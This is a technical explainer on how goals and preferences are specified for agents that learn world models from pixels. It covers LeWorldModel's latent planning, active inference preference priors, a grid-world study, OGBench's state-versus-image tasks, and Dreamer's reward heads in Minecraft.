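# Specifying goals and preferences for agents that learn world models from pixels

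## What a learned world model is and where a goal can enter it

A world model is a learned model that predicts what an agent will observe next, given its actions. The agent may be a robot arm, a character in a video game or a dot on a simulated table, and its observations are often camera images. With a good enough world model, the agent can predict the results of different actions before taking any of them.

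A model that predicts where a block will slide contains no information about where the block should end up, so someone has to supply that goal. This is easy in a hand-written simulator, because the programmer already has a symbolic state, a description of the situation in named variables such as "agent at row 3, column 5", and can write the goal as a condition on those variables. A model learned from pixels represents the situation as a latent state, a compact vector or code whose entries have no names, so a person has no obvious way to write a goal in terms of them.

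### From one image to an imagined future

*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes a small world model of about 15 million parameters, trained on recorded episodes without rewards or task descriptions. One of the paper's environments is Push-T, where a blue dot must push a T-shaped block into a target position.

A single frame of Push-T is 224 pixels on a side with three colour values per pixel, or about 150,000 numbers. A network called the encoder cuts the frame into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, processes them together and outputs a latent state of 192 numbers, written $z_t$. A second network, the predictor, takes $z_t$ together with the latent states of the two previous frames and the actions, and outputs an estimate $\hat z_{t+1}$ of the next latent state. The rule the predictor has learned is called the latent dynamics. To look further ahead, the system feeds $\hat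 z_{t+1}$ back into the predictor with another action, then does the same with the result. The resulting chain of latent states, which contains no images, is called an imagined rollout.

Maes and colleagues trained small extra networks, called probes, to read physical quantities off the 192 numbers of the latent state. A linear probe's estimates correlated with the true values at 0.986 for the block's position and 0.902 for its angle, so the latent state does contain this information. But no entry of the vector is labelled "block angle", and training the probes required examples labelled with the quantities they were meant to find.

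An agent can rarely determine its situation from one image, because a still frame shows where objects are but not how fast they are moving, and some objects may be out of view. For example, in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) tested their agent PlaNet on a task in which a cart could move out of a fixed camera's view. The standard formalism for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a hidden state $s_t$ changes in response to actions and produces an image $o_t$ that only partly reveals it. The agent therefore has to use earlier images and actions to maintain a belief about the hidden state.

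PlaNet splits the latent state into a deterministic part, which works as a memory, and a random part, which lets the model represent several possible futures. Without the random part, the model can represent only one future, and a planner can easily exploit its mistakes. The deterministic part is needed because a purely random state has trouble retaining information over several steps. Partial observability also limits goals, since a picture of a desired outcome does not specify anything it does not show.

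### Reconstructing images or predicting latent states

PlaNet learned its latent state by reconstruction. During training, a decoder reconstructed each image from the latent state, and the error pushed the encoder to keep the information needed to do so. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) used the same general approach in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* to train the third version of Dreamer, a later agent from the same line of work.

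The usual complaint about reconstruction is that it rewards the wrong things. In *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action*, a survey of deep learning methods for active inference, Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues (2022) point out that pixel-by-pixel error can be low even when the model ignores a small object that matters and spends much of its capacity on the exact texture of a wall.

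LeWorldModel belongs to a family that drops the decoder, known as joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPA). Its main training loss compares the predicted latent state with the one the encoder produces from the real next frame:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = \|\hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1}\|^2$$

With this loss alone, the encoder can map every image to the same vector, which makes prediction perfect but the latent state useless. This failure is called collapse. Maes and colleagues prevent it with a second term that pushes the latent states in each training batch towards a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, spread equally in all directions. The term projects the states onto 1,024 random directions and penalises departures from a bell curve along each. DINO-WM, another model of this family, avoids collapse by using a frozen encoder pretrained on a large image collection.

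*A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) compares the two objectives on a simulated point mass and finds that latent prediction degrades less as the images get noisier and the goal gets further away, with the widest gap at 25 planning steps. The review *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that V-JEPA 2-AC, a latent model for robots, needs about 16 seconds to plan an action, against about 4 minutes for planning by generating pixels. This speed advantage applies to video generators but not to PlaNet, which doesn't use its decoder during planning.

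A broader comparison is less flattering to latent prediction as such. Song, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LaLa-World*, retrained several world models on the same reward-free data and gave them all the same planner. Over five simulated domains Dreamer's model averaged 30.2% success, LeWorldModel 28.1% and DINO-WM 62.3%. The two-point gap between the first two is within the margin of error, so the frozen, pretrained encoder looks like the bigger factor. (The set-up also stripped Dreamer of the rewards it normally learns from, and on Push-T alone LeWorldModel did far better, 59.4% to 32.3%.)

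The decoder also matters for specifying a goal, because it lets a person look at an imagined future and judge it. Without a decoder, the prediction is a list of numbers, and Mazzaglia and colleagues ask how such an agent can recognise that it has reached a preferred outcome.

### Planning at decision time and training in imagination

The survey *World Models* (2026) distinguishes two main ways to turn predictions into behaviour. One is to search over actions at the moment of decision, and the other is to use imagined experience to train a policy, a network that maps situations directly to actions.

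LeWorldModel searches, using the cross-entropy method. On Push-T a round of planning goes like this:

1. Draw 300 random action sequences from a Gaussian distribution. Each is five model steps long, which covers 25 timesteps of the simulator.
2. Roll each sequence out through the latent dynamics and compute a cost for where it ends.
3. Keep the 30 sequences with the lowest cost.
4. Refit the mean and variance of the Gaussian to those 30, and draw another 300 from it.
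5. After at most 30 repetitions, take the mean as the plan.

That makes up to 9,000 imagined rollouts per plan, which LeWorldModel completes in under a second. The agent then carries out some or all of the plan, looks at the new image and plans again. This outer loop, called model-predictive control, is used because prediction errors build up over a rollout and a new image resets them. PlaNet replanned at every step, whereas Maes and colleagues carried out all five planned steps before replanning. The search isn't guaranteed to find the best plan, and it gets harder as the number of action variables grows.

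The goal enters at the second step, through the cost. PlaNet uses a reward head, a network that predicts reward from the latent state, and adds up its predictions along the rollout. LeWorldModel instead measures how far the last predicted latent state is from the encoding of a goal image.

During training, Dreamer starts from situations in its stored experience, predicts 16 steps ahead with its world model, and uses the predictions to train two networks. A critic learns to estimate the total reward to come, including reward beyond the sixteenth step, and an actor learns to choose actions that lead to high estimates. In the real environment, the actor picks each action without any search.

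A planner can take a new goal immediately, because only the cost function changes and the world model stays the same. A trained actor has the goal built into its weights, so a new goal means more training unless the designer made the goal an input to the network from the start.

### Goals as probabilities

Active inference, which began as a theory of the brain, describes goals in different terms. It assumes that an agent acts to stay in a restricted set of preferred states. The designer writes the goal as a preference prior, a probability distribution $\tilde p(o)$ that gives high probability to what the agent should bring about. Although this distribution is called a prior, Champion, Bowman and colleagues stress in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* that it is not part of the agent's model of its environment. The model predicts what will happen, and the preference prior is a target to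 compare that prediction with.

The agent scores each plan $\pi$ by its expected free energy, and lower is better. One standard form is

$$G(\pi) = -\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(o\mid\pi)}\big[\ln \tilde p(o)\big]}_{\text{preference term}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(o\mid\pi)}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(s\mid o,\pi)\,\|\,q(s\mid\pi)\big)\Big]}_{\text{information term}}$$

Here $q$ is the agent's forecast under the plan. The preference term, often called pragmatic value, is high when the plan leads to outcomes that the preference prior makes probable. The information term, or epistemic value, uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, which measures how much one distribution differs from another, to calculate how far the agent's belief about the hidden state would move after the observation. An agent that has to handle objects in a dark room does better if it finds the light switch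 first, and the information term gives value to that step.

A small example shows how the terms trade off. Suppose the preference prior gives 0.9 to a good outcome and 0.1 to a bad one. Plan A reaches the good outcome 80% of the time and gives the agent no information. Its preference term is $0.8\ln 0.9 + 0.2\ln 0.1 \approx -0.54$, so it scores 0.54. Plan B reaches the good outcome 50% of the time, and its preference term is about $-1.20$. Plan B wins only if its information term exceeds 0.66, which is close to the maximum of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ for an outcome with two possible values.

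The link to reward takes two lines. Suppose a designer already has a reward function $R(o)$ and sets $\tilde p(o) = \exp(R(o))/Z$, where the constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(o\mid\pi)}\big[\ln \tilde p(o)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{q(o\mid\pi)}\big[R(o)\big] - \ln Z$$

and since $Z$ is the same for every plan, ranking plans by the preference term is ranking them by expected reward. The whole score still differs from expected reward, because the information term remains. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) puts a dial on the difference by making the preference proportional to $\exp(\beta R)$. It proves, for fully observed environments, that as $\beta$ grows without limit the action sequence with the lowest expected free energy also maximises expected reward. Among equally rewarding sequences, it is the one that keeps the most future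 states open.

At ordinary values of $\beta$, doubling every reward halves the relative weight an active inference agent gives to information, but doesn't change the choices of a pure reward maximiser. A designer who writes a preference prior therefore chooses both the goal and how strongly the agent prefers it. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) lists that strength as one of two free choices. The other is whether the preference stays fixed or changes from one time step to the next. A changing preference can mark out a route.

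The formula also covers planners whose builders never mention active inference. *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026) shows that if the preference prior is a Gaussian centred on the encoded goal, the preference term reduces to a scaled squared distance plus a constant. This is equivalent to LeWorldModel's planning objective. LeWorldModel omits the information term, and according to the paper, no current JEPA world model computes it.

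### Where a goal can enter

Mazzaglia and colleagues sort the options into four: rewards, preferences over observations, preferences over the agent's internal states, and preferences that the agent learns.

A reward signal is the most familiar way to specify a goal. The exponential link lets an active inference agent reuse any reward function written for reinforcement learning. *Active inference* (Sajid, Ball and colleagues, 2019) goes further and treats reward as one more observation that the agent may or may not prefer. But rewards do not occur naturally, so someone has to write the function, and Mazzaglia and colleagues judge that the approach works well only in well-engineered environments.

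Specifying a preference over observations takes much less effort, since the person only has to provide an image of the environment in the desired condition. But matching an image is hard because so many of its pixels are irrelevant to the goal, and the 2022 survey found that researchers had rarely tried it with active inference systems.

Preferences over latent states are the easiest for a planner to use. *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* (2026) defines its preferences this way because the rollout already consists of latent states, so the planner can score them without decoding anything. These preferences are harder for people to specify, since Champion and colleagues note that a learned latent space may be entangled and hard to interpret. The common solution is to choose a preferred image and let the encoder convert it into a latent vector. This works, but it ties the goal to one encoder.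 After retraining, the old vector may represent something else, even though the image still shows the intended goal.

Champion and colleagues also found that a designer cannot always set preferences over observations and states independently. Suppose a sensor correctly reports which of two hidden states an agent is in 60% of the time, and the designer wants the first reading 80% of the time. This is impossible, because even an agent that never left the first state would get that reading only 60% of the time. Solving for the state preferences that would produce the 80% target gives "probabilities" of 2 and −1. An agent that uses only one kind of preference avoids this contradiction.

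The last option is for the agent to learn its preferences, either from people, for instance through expert demonstrations, or from its own experience. Demonstrations convey a human's intention, but somebody has to perform the task. Learning from experience takes less human effort but is riskier. In the scheme that Sajid and colleagues describe, the agent comes to prefer the outcomes it finds it can achieve, and they concede that it may settle into a niche that would count as reward-minimising in reinforcement learning.

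## A grid world: goals over named states and over images

Goals are easiest to specify in a world small enough that every state can be listed. In *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025), Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri put active inference agents in a three-by-three grid. Every agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the bottom right. The grid has no obstacles, actions are deterministic, and the agent always observes which cell it is in. The agent has 200 episodes of five time steps each to learn what its four actions do.

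The designer writes the goal by hand as a preference prior over the nine cells, a list of nine probabilities. The ninth number always refers to the bottom right corner, so the designer can set it without knowing what the agent has learned.

### Hard goals, soft goals and goal shaping

A hard goal puts nearly all the probability on one cell. A soft goal spreads it out according to Manhattan distance, the number of horizontal and vertical moves to the target, so cells near the corner also get some probability. The designer can also change the preference at each time step to mark out a path, which is called goal shaping. Combining these choices gives four kinds of agent, and ten of each were trained.

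The agents choose among all 256 sequences of four actions. Only six of these reach the corner, by moving right twice and down twice in some order. With hard goals and shaping, all ten agents reached the corner in every episode from the eighth on. With soft goals and shaping, they took longer, and some still failed occasionally late in training.

Agents without shaping did worse. Their success rate rose, fell sharply around episode 50, and then recovered to at least 60% in most episodes. Those with soft goals spent 15% of all time steps in the goal cell, and those with hard goals spent 14.2%. The maximum is 20% because the corner is four moves away. The difference between soft and hard goals is too small to mean much with ten agents of each kind.

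The sharp fall comes from how these agents score their plans. Their expected free energy contains a quantity called risk, the divergence between the agent's forecast of where it will be and the preference prior:

$$\text{risk}_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(s_t\mid\pi)\,\|\,\tilde p(s_t)\big) = -\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\ln \tilde p(s_t)\big] - H\big[q(s_t\mid\pi)\big]$$

The entropy $H$ is large when the forecast is spread over many cells. Because the formula subtracts $H$, an agent that cannot predict where a plan leads can assign that plan a low risk.

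Suppose a hard goal assigns probability 0.92 to the corner and 0.01 to each other cell. A forecast that is certain of the corner has a risk of 0.08, one certain of any other cell has a risk of 4.61, and one spread evenly over all nine cells has a risk of 1.91. A well-practised plan that reaches the corner on its last move spends three steps in other cells first, so its total risk is $3 \times 4.61 + 0.08 \approx 13.9$. A plan the agent has hardly ever tried has a nearly even forecast at each step, so its total is $4 \times 1.91 \approx 7.6$, which is better even if the plan never reaches the corner. With hard goals and shaping, the plan that follows the marked path has a total of about 0.3, easily the lowest.

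Torresan and colleagues found this pattern in their agents, which sometimes rated failing plans above successful ones. Two features of the agents limited the harm. The agents also weigh how well each plan explains what they have observed, which counts against unfamiliar plans. And instead of just following the top-rated plan, they add up the probabilities of all the plans that include each action, so the six successful plans together can outweigh a failing one.

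The agents with shaping settled on one of the six routes and learned less about what their actions do elsewhere, while the agents without it found all six and learned more of the grid's dynamics. The paper suggests that the agents without shaping might cope better if a route were blocked, but the experiment didn't test this. A very detailed goal can therefore limit the experience available to an agent that is still learning its world model. Shaping also requires the designer to know a route in advance, which is easy in a nine-cell grid but may be impossible in a harder environment.

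### The same goal for an agent with a camera

Now suppose the agent sees the grid through a camera, as a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of goal-reaching tasks, uses this image size. Each observation is then 12,288 numbers instead of one of nine cells.

Building a preference prior from rewards requires one reward for each possible observation. The grid with named states needs nine. An image consists of 12,288 numbers, each with 256 possible brightness levels, so there are roughly $10^{29{,}592}$ possible images, too many to list. The designer instead needs a rule that assigns a reward to any image, and the rule has to capture what "the agent is in the corner" looks like.

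One obstacle is that a single state corresponds to many images. A shadow, a change of lighting or a small camera movement produces a new picture of the same cell, and if the preference is for one picture, the agent gets no credit for reaching the others. The agent's body adds more variation. In OGBench's AntMaze tasks, a four-legged robot has to reach a place in a maze, and only its position counts. A picture of the robot at the goal also specifies a leg posture, which is irrelevant to the task.

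The pixels that do matter may also be very few. Suppose the agent is a white dot of 4 by 4 pixels on a black background, with brightness running from 0 to 1. Moving the dot to another cell changes 32 pixels, 16 where it was and 16 where it now is. With three colour values per pixel, the squared difference between the two images is 96. If the dot stays where it is and the background brightens from 0 to 0.1, the squared difference is about 122. Measured pixel by pixel, the agent in the right cell under slightly brighter light is further from the goal picture than the agent in the wrong cell. (Contrastive Active Inference, which takes a picture as the preferred outcome, replaces this kind of comparison.)

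An encoder that learns to ignore the lighting can also ignore too much. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026) studies goal encodings trained to predict value, meaning how good a situation is for reaching the goal. These encodings filter out visual noise, but they also lose features the agent needs to choose its actions.

An image may not show the whole state, in which case a more accurate encoder wouldn't help. If the camera follows the agent closely, the four corners of a bare grid could look much the same. One of OGBench's robot-arm tasks requires putting a cube in a drawer and closing it. If the drawer were opaque, a photograph of the finished task would look the same as one of an empty closed drawer with the cube out of shot.

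Park and colleagues designed their image tasks to avoid this. They coloured the maze floor so that a single frame shows the robot's location, and they made the robot arm transparent so that it doesn't hide objects. These are sensible choices for comparing learning algorithms, but they mean that high scores on OGBench are little evidence of how well an algorithm handles goals that a camera can't fully see.

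### Why latent coordinates have no fixed meaning

A designer could write the preference over latent states instead of pixels. A latent state may have only a few numbers, and if the first tracked the agent's column, the goal could be as simple as "first coordinate equals 3". But training the model to predict doesn't by itself determine what each coordinate tracks.

To see this, take any world model with encoder $E$ and latent dynamics $f_a$ for each action $a$, so that

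$$z_t = E(o_t), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = f_a(z_t)$$

Now choose any invertible map $g$ from the latent space to itself and build a second model:

$$E' = g\circ E, \qquad f'_a = g\circ f_a\circ g^{-1}$$

Its prediction from the same image is

$$f'_a\big(E'(o_t)\big) = g\Big(f_a\big(g^{-1}(g(E(o_t)))\big)\Big) = g\big(f_a(E(o_t))\big) = g(\hat z_{t+1})$$

The inverse $g^{-1}$ cancels the $g$ before it at each step of a rollout, so every latent state that the second model predicts is the first model's latent state with $g$ applied. If the first model has a decoder or reward head $D$, the second can use $D\circ g^{-1}$, which gives the same images or rewards, so no observation could favor one model over the other.

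Suppose the first model stores the agent's position as (column, row), measured from the middle of a large grid. The agent is at $(3,1)$. Let $g$ be a rotation by 90 degrees, which sends $(x,y)$ to $(-y,x)$. The second model stores the same position as $(-1,3)$. In the first model, moving right adds $(1,0)$ and leads to $(4,1)$. In the second, it adds $(0,1)$ and leads to $(-1,4)$, which is $(4,1)$ rotated, so both models predict the move perfectly.

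The rule "first coordinate equals 3" picks out column 3 in the first model. In the second, the first coordinate is minus the row, so the rule picks out row −3, and an agent that was supposed to go right goes down instead (if row numbers increase upwards). Retraining the first model from new random weights could produce the second, and its predictions would not reveal the change.

A goal image avoids this, because the new encoder can encode it again. A rotation leaves all distances unchanged, so a planner that looks for the latent state closest to the goal makes the same choices. But other invertible maps can change distances. Suppose the goal is at $(0,0)$ and the agent can reach either $(1,0)$, which is closer, or $(0,3)$. If $g$ stretches the first coordinate by a factor of ten, the options become $(10,0)$ and $(0,3)$, and the planner chooses the second.

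Some training penalties rule out such maps. LeWorldModel's penalty, SIGReg, pushes the latent states towards a fixed Gaussian distribution. Stretching or shifting the states changes their distribution, but rotating or reflecting them does not. Rotations and reflections also leave the size of every prediction error unchanged, so LeWorldModel's training loss does not favour $(3,1)$ over $(-1,3)$, apart from chance differences in the random directions that the penalty samples. Some curved maps also preserve the distribution, such as one that rotates each point about the centre by an angle that depends on the point's distance from the centre. These maps do change prediction errors, so the prediction loss may tell them apart when the model is imperfect.

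Another common penalty, VICReg, keeps the variance of each coordinate above a minimum and pushes the correlations between coordinates towards zero. If the coordinates are uncorrelated and all have the same variance, rotating them doesn't change the penalty. If their variances all differ, the only rotations and reflections that keep the correlations at zero are those that reorder the coordinates or flip their signs. This is a much smaller set, but it still doesn't determine what the first coordinate represents.

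Hu and Xu (2026) object in *VPFlow* that such penalties give the latent space only a statistical meaning. They train their world model to predict how far each imagined state is from the goal, using a score computed from temporal distance, without requiring it to match the next latent state. On an image task with one cube, this model succeeded 79.2% of the time. When they trained it to predict latent states instead, with no penalty, the encoder collapsed and success fell to zero. Adding SIGReg improved results on their image tasks, but they remained below those of the model trained to predict distance to the goal.

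This gives a fixed meaning to the model's output, an estimate of progress towards the goal, but not to its coordinates. The network that reads the score off the latent state learns along with the encoder, so it can absorb any $g$ just as a decoder can. Names for the coordinates have to come from somewhere else, such as labelled examples or a model with built-in structure. (AXIOM, for instance, recovers objects from pixels.)

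### OGBench's paired tasks

OGBench allows a comparison of the two kinds of goal because many of its tasks have both a state-based and an image-based version. The agent learns from a fixed set of recordings without rewards, then must reach whatever goal state the tester gives it. Each task has five start-goal pairs, and the score is the average success rate over them.

In the state-based version, the observation and the goal are short vectors. *Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists 29 numbers for AntMaze, 28 for moving one cube, and 40 for Scene, where a robot arm handles a cube, a drawer, a window and two locks. In the image-based version, both are 64 by 64 images.

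Hu and Xu ran the same method on both versions. These are some of their success rates:

| Task | From state | From images |
|---|---|---|
| AntMaze, medium | 96% | 96% |
| AntMaze, giant | 33% | 10% |
| One cube | 98% | 83% |
| Two cubes | 60% | 30% |
| Three cubes | 10% | 20% |
| Scene | 78% | 33% |
| Button puzzle, 3 by 3 | 93% | 20% |
| Button puzzle, 4 by 4 | 79% | 26% |
| Average of all 13 paired tasks | 55.6% | 37.6% |

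The average gap is 18 points. The paper's headline average for state-based tasks is higher, at 63.2%, but that figure includes four simple maze tasks that the paper does not pair with image versions.

The gap depends heavily on the learning method. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) reports 98% from state and 91% from images on the 3 by 3 puzzle, where Hu and Xu's method lost 73 points. On the 4 by 4 puzzle, Jeon and Lee's method scored 93% from images and 73% from state. However, they trained the image agents for half as many steps, on smaller batches, and used a different procedure for turning learned values into actions. Any of these differences could have affected the scores, so the 4 by 4 result doesn't show that images are easier.

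Results from images alone also vary widely. *Chain-of-Goals Hierarchical Policy for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) reports 98% on the one-cube task and 95% in the medium maze, so perceiving the scene and interpreting the goal image pose little difficulty in those tasks. *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 96.2% in the medium maze but only 13.8% in the giant one. Both mazes use the same camera and kind of goal image, so much of that drop probably comes from the longer route.

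Even a gap measured with one method and identical training would be hard to interpret, because switching from state to images changes both what the agent sees and how it receives its goal. An agent that fails to move a cube to the right place may not have located the cube, or it may have located the cube but treated the arm's position in the goal image as part of the goal. Both count as the same failure. The state-based version isn't a clean baseline either, because its goal is a full state vector, which can include details irrelevant to success. In AntMaze, success depends on only two of the vector's 29 numbers, the robot's coordinates in the maze.

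An experimenter could separate the two difficulties by keeping the camera images but replacing the goal picture with a short description of what matters for the goal. OGBench provides such goals, called oracle representations, which in its mazes contain only the target position. The improvement over the goal picture would then reflect the difficulty of specifying the goal. Perception would account for the remaining gap to a state-based agent given the same short goal.

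Another approach is to keep the agent fixed and change only how it encodes the goal. *Dual Goal Representations* (2025) compares six goal encodings across three learning algorithms, on 13 state-based and 7 image-based tasks. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* uses a single hierarchical agent and replaces an encoding trained on value with one trained on choosing actions, which helped most with images. At least part of the difficulty with images therefore comes from how the agent represents its goal.

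World models that plan in latent space do far worse on these tasks. Hu and Xu tested LeWorldModel and two other latent planners on the 13 image-based tasks, and all three scored zero on 12 of them. The way these planners search may matter as much as the way they measure distance to the goal. When Hu and Xu made their own method search directly over actions, as these planners do, its average score over all 30 state and image tasks fell from 52.1% to 10.0%. With no search, it scored 28.0%. This is probably because a search over raw actions finds sequences unlike any in the recordings. The model's predictions for such sequences are unreliable, so a bad plan can look good.

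## Dreamer: a reward predicted from the latent state

Dreamer's goal is given as a numerical reward, which the environment returns with the image at every time step. A small network, the reward head, learns to predict that reward from the latent state, so nobody has to know what any latent coordinate means. If retraining rotates or stretches the latent space, a new reward head can learn from the same recorded rewards.

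Dreamer can learn to predict reward only if someone has written a program that computes it. In the usual benchmarks, that program reads the simulator's symbolic state, so the designer still defines the goal in terms of named variables, but does so outside the agent.

### Training the reward head

Like PlaNet's, the latent state of the third version, DreamerV3, has a memory $h_t$ and a random part $z_t$. From these, separate networks predict the image $x_t$, the reward $r_t$ and a flag $c_t$, which is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends. Hafner and colleagues train them with the loss

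$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = -\ln p(x_t\mid z_t,h_t) - \ln p(r_t\mid z_t,h_t) - \ln p(c_t\mid z_t,h_t)$$

The middle term is the reward loss, which is small when the reward head gave a high probability to the reward the agent received. Two other losses train the latent dynamics and keep the latent states predictable.

Rewards can be hundredths in one environment and thousands in another, so the head outputs probabilities over bins that are close together near zero and far apart elsewhere. The training target divides its weight between the two bins nearest to the true reward. If two neighbouring bins are at 0 and 2, a reward of 0.5 puts a weight of 0.75 on the first and 0.25 on the second, and the loss is $-(0.75\ln p_0 + 0.25\ln p_2)$. The predicted reward is the average of the bin values, weighted by the head's probabilities. A reward of 1,000 therefore doesn't produce a training signal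 a thousand times stronger than a reward of 1.

The reward loss also adjusts the encoder, which could make the latent state specific to the task. Hafner and colleagues tested this on 14 tasks by preventing the latent state from being shaped by either the reward and value signals or the reconstruction signal. Performance depended mostly on the reconstruction signal. Dreamer's latent state is therefore largely a general description of the scene, and the goal is specified through a one-layer network on top of it.

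### From predicted rewards to a policy

Dreamer trains its actor and critic on imagined rollouts, where the environment supplies no rewards. Every reward in a rollout is the reward head's prediction. To judge an imagined action, Dreamer combines these predictions with the critic's estimates $v_t$ in a quantity called the λ-return:

$$R^\lambda_t = r_t + \gamma c_t\big((1-\lambda)\,v_{t+1} + \lambda R^\lambda_{t+1}\big), \qquad R^\lambda_T = v_T$$

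The discount $\gamma = 0.997$ makes later rewards count slightly less. The setting $\lambda = 0.95$ determines how far the calculation relies on the rest of the rollout instead of the critic's estimate for the next state. (The published formula has $v_t$ in place of $v_{t+1}$. The standard definition uses the next state, because $v_t$ already includes $r_t$.)

Take three imagined steps with predicted rewards of 0, 1 and −0.1, in an episode that continues throughout. The critic's estimates for the four states are $v_1 = 1.6$, $v_2 = 1.5$, $v_3 = 0.8$ and $v_4 = 1.0$. The calculation runs backwards from $R_4 = v_4 = 1.0$:

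$$R_3 = -0.1 + 0.997\,(0.05\times 1.0 + 0.95\times 1.0) = 0.897$$
$$R_2 = 1 + 0.997\,(0.05\times 0.8 + 0.95\times 0.897) \approx 1.889$$
$$R_1 = 0 + 0.997\,(0.05\times 1.5 + 0.95\times 1.889) \approx 1.864$$

The critic estimated 1.6 for the first state and the rollout gave 1.864, so the update makes the first action more likely. It also moves the critic's estimate towards 1.864. A small bonus for randomness keeps the actor exploring.

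Two related systems also use predicted rewards. MuZero searches over discrete actions with a model that learns from task signals such as reward and value, without reconstructing images. TD-MPC2 also uses reward to train its model and combines a policy network with planning over continuous actions.

### DreamerV3 and the Minecraft diamond

Hafner and colleagues ran DreamerV3 on more than 150 tasks in eight domains with the same settings, using one graphics processor per agent. The hardest task was finding a diamond in the video game Minecraft, where every episode starts in a new random world. The player has to gather wood, make a series of tools and dig deep underground, which takes an experienced person about 20 minutes.

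*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, gives the reward rule. The agent gets +1 the first time in an episode that it obtains each of 12 items: a log, a plank, a stick, a crafting table, a wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, a stone pickaxe, iron ore, a furnace, an iron ingot, an iron pickaxe and finally the diamond. It also loses 0.01 for each heart of health lost and gains 0.01 for each restored.

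The agents in all ten training runs found a diamond within 100 million steps, without human examples. But by the end of training they were finding one in only 0.4% of episodes. *TransDreamerV3* (2025), which replaces parts of the model with a transformer, suggests that DreamerV3's limited long-term memory may be the reason.

The reward rule is better described as "get as far along the list of milestones as you can" than as "find a diamond". A diamond earns +1, the same as a plank, so an agent can score well without ever finding one. The milestones add up to 12, and DreamerV3's average return was 9.1.

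Besides a 64 by 64 pixel image, this agent received counts of more than 400 kinds of item, its health, hunger and breath levels, and the largest number of each item it had held so far in the episode. These maximum counts indicated which milestones it had already reached.

### Dreamer 4 and rewards from recordings

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained Dreamer 4 without the extra inputs or any practice in the game. The agent learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, with larger images (360 by 640 pixels). It used ordinary mouse and keyboard controls instead of DreamerV3's special crafting commands.

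Dreamer 4 has about 2 billion parameters, ten times as many as DreamerV3's default. Its training has three phases. First, the world model learns to compress the video and predict what follows each action. The researchers then add a task label as an input, and train two new heads. The policy head learns to copy the recorded players, and the reward head learns to predict when a task succeeds. In the last phase, they freeze the world model and the reward head, and improve the policy by reinforcement learning on imagined rollouts.

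The reward comes from events logged with the recordings, such as "mined iron ore" or "crafted a furnace". These events define 20 tasks, each with a reward of 1 on success and 0 otherwise. The simulator's symbolic state therefore still defines the goal when the data are labelled, but after that the reward head has to predict the reward from the latent state.

At test time the researchers also gave the agent a fixed list of 25 instructions with counts, beginning with ten logs and ending with diamonds. This resembles the goal shaping in the grid world. The success rates below, measured over 1,000 hour-long episodes, show how much the list matters. All three agents use the same kind of world model.

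| Item obtained | Copying players, no task input | Copying players, with tasks and route | After training in imagination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 92.6% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Stone pickaxe | 38.4% | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Iron ingot | 1.2% | 27.8% | 39.5% |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.1% | 16.9% | 29.0% |
| Diamond | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

Adding the tasks and the route raised success on the iron pickaxe by about 17 points, before any reinforcement learning. Training on predicted rewards added another 12, and only the agent trained this way found diamonds, in seven of 1,000 episodes. Hafner and colleagues leave the automatic discovery of intermediate goals to future work.

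Dreamer 4's 0.7% isn't comparable with DreamerV3's 0.4%. Dreamer 4 had twice as long per episode and a route to follow, but it had never played the game and had to read its inventory from the screen.

Researchers still use DreamerV3 as a baseline in 2026. In the reward-free comparison by Song and colleagues, TD-MPC2's model reached goal images with an average success rate of 17.7%, 12.5 percentage points below Dreamer's. Removing the reward probably hurts TD-MPC2 more because Dreamer can still learn from reconstruction.

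### The reward rules behind the benchmarks

The DeepMind Control Suite is a set of simulated bodies with tasks such as balancing, reaching and running. In the task Cheetah Run, a two-legged body has to run forwards, and its reward depends on its forward speed $v$ in metres per second:

$$r = \max\big(0, \min(v/10,\, 1)\big)$$

The simulator stores the speed as a variable, so the rule fits on one line. Google DeepMind (2020) describes simulation software that makes such rules even easier to write by letting code look up the height of a fingertip by the name "fingertip" instead of by its position in an array. An agent with a camera has to infer the speed from several frames. DreamerV3 did this well, scoring 836 out of a possible 1,000 on Cheetah Run from images in the 2023 version of the paper, an average reward equivalent to about 8.4 metres per second.

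The same paper tested 18 of these tasks both from images and from symbolic state. DreamerV3's scores average 794 from images after a million steps, and 754 from state after half a million. These averages are calculated from the individual task scores, as the paper's summary rows appear to swap the mean and median. The comparison shows that, with enough experience, agents given the goal as a reward can score about as well from images as from state. It doesn't show that images are as easy to learn from, because the image-based agents had twice as much experience. In OGBench, where the goal itself was an image, Hu and Xu's method averaged 18 points lower from images than from state.

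Crafter is a two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft. In *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021), the agent receives a reward of +1 the first time in an episode that it unlocks each of 22 achievements, −0.1 for each health point lost and +0.1 for each one regained. *CrafterDojo* (2025), a set of research tools for the game, uses the same rule. The agent sees only a 64 by 64 image. The environment also keeps exact item counts, achievement counts, the player's coordinates and a labelled map, but the benchmark's rules don't allow the agent to observe them.

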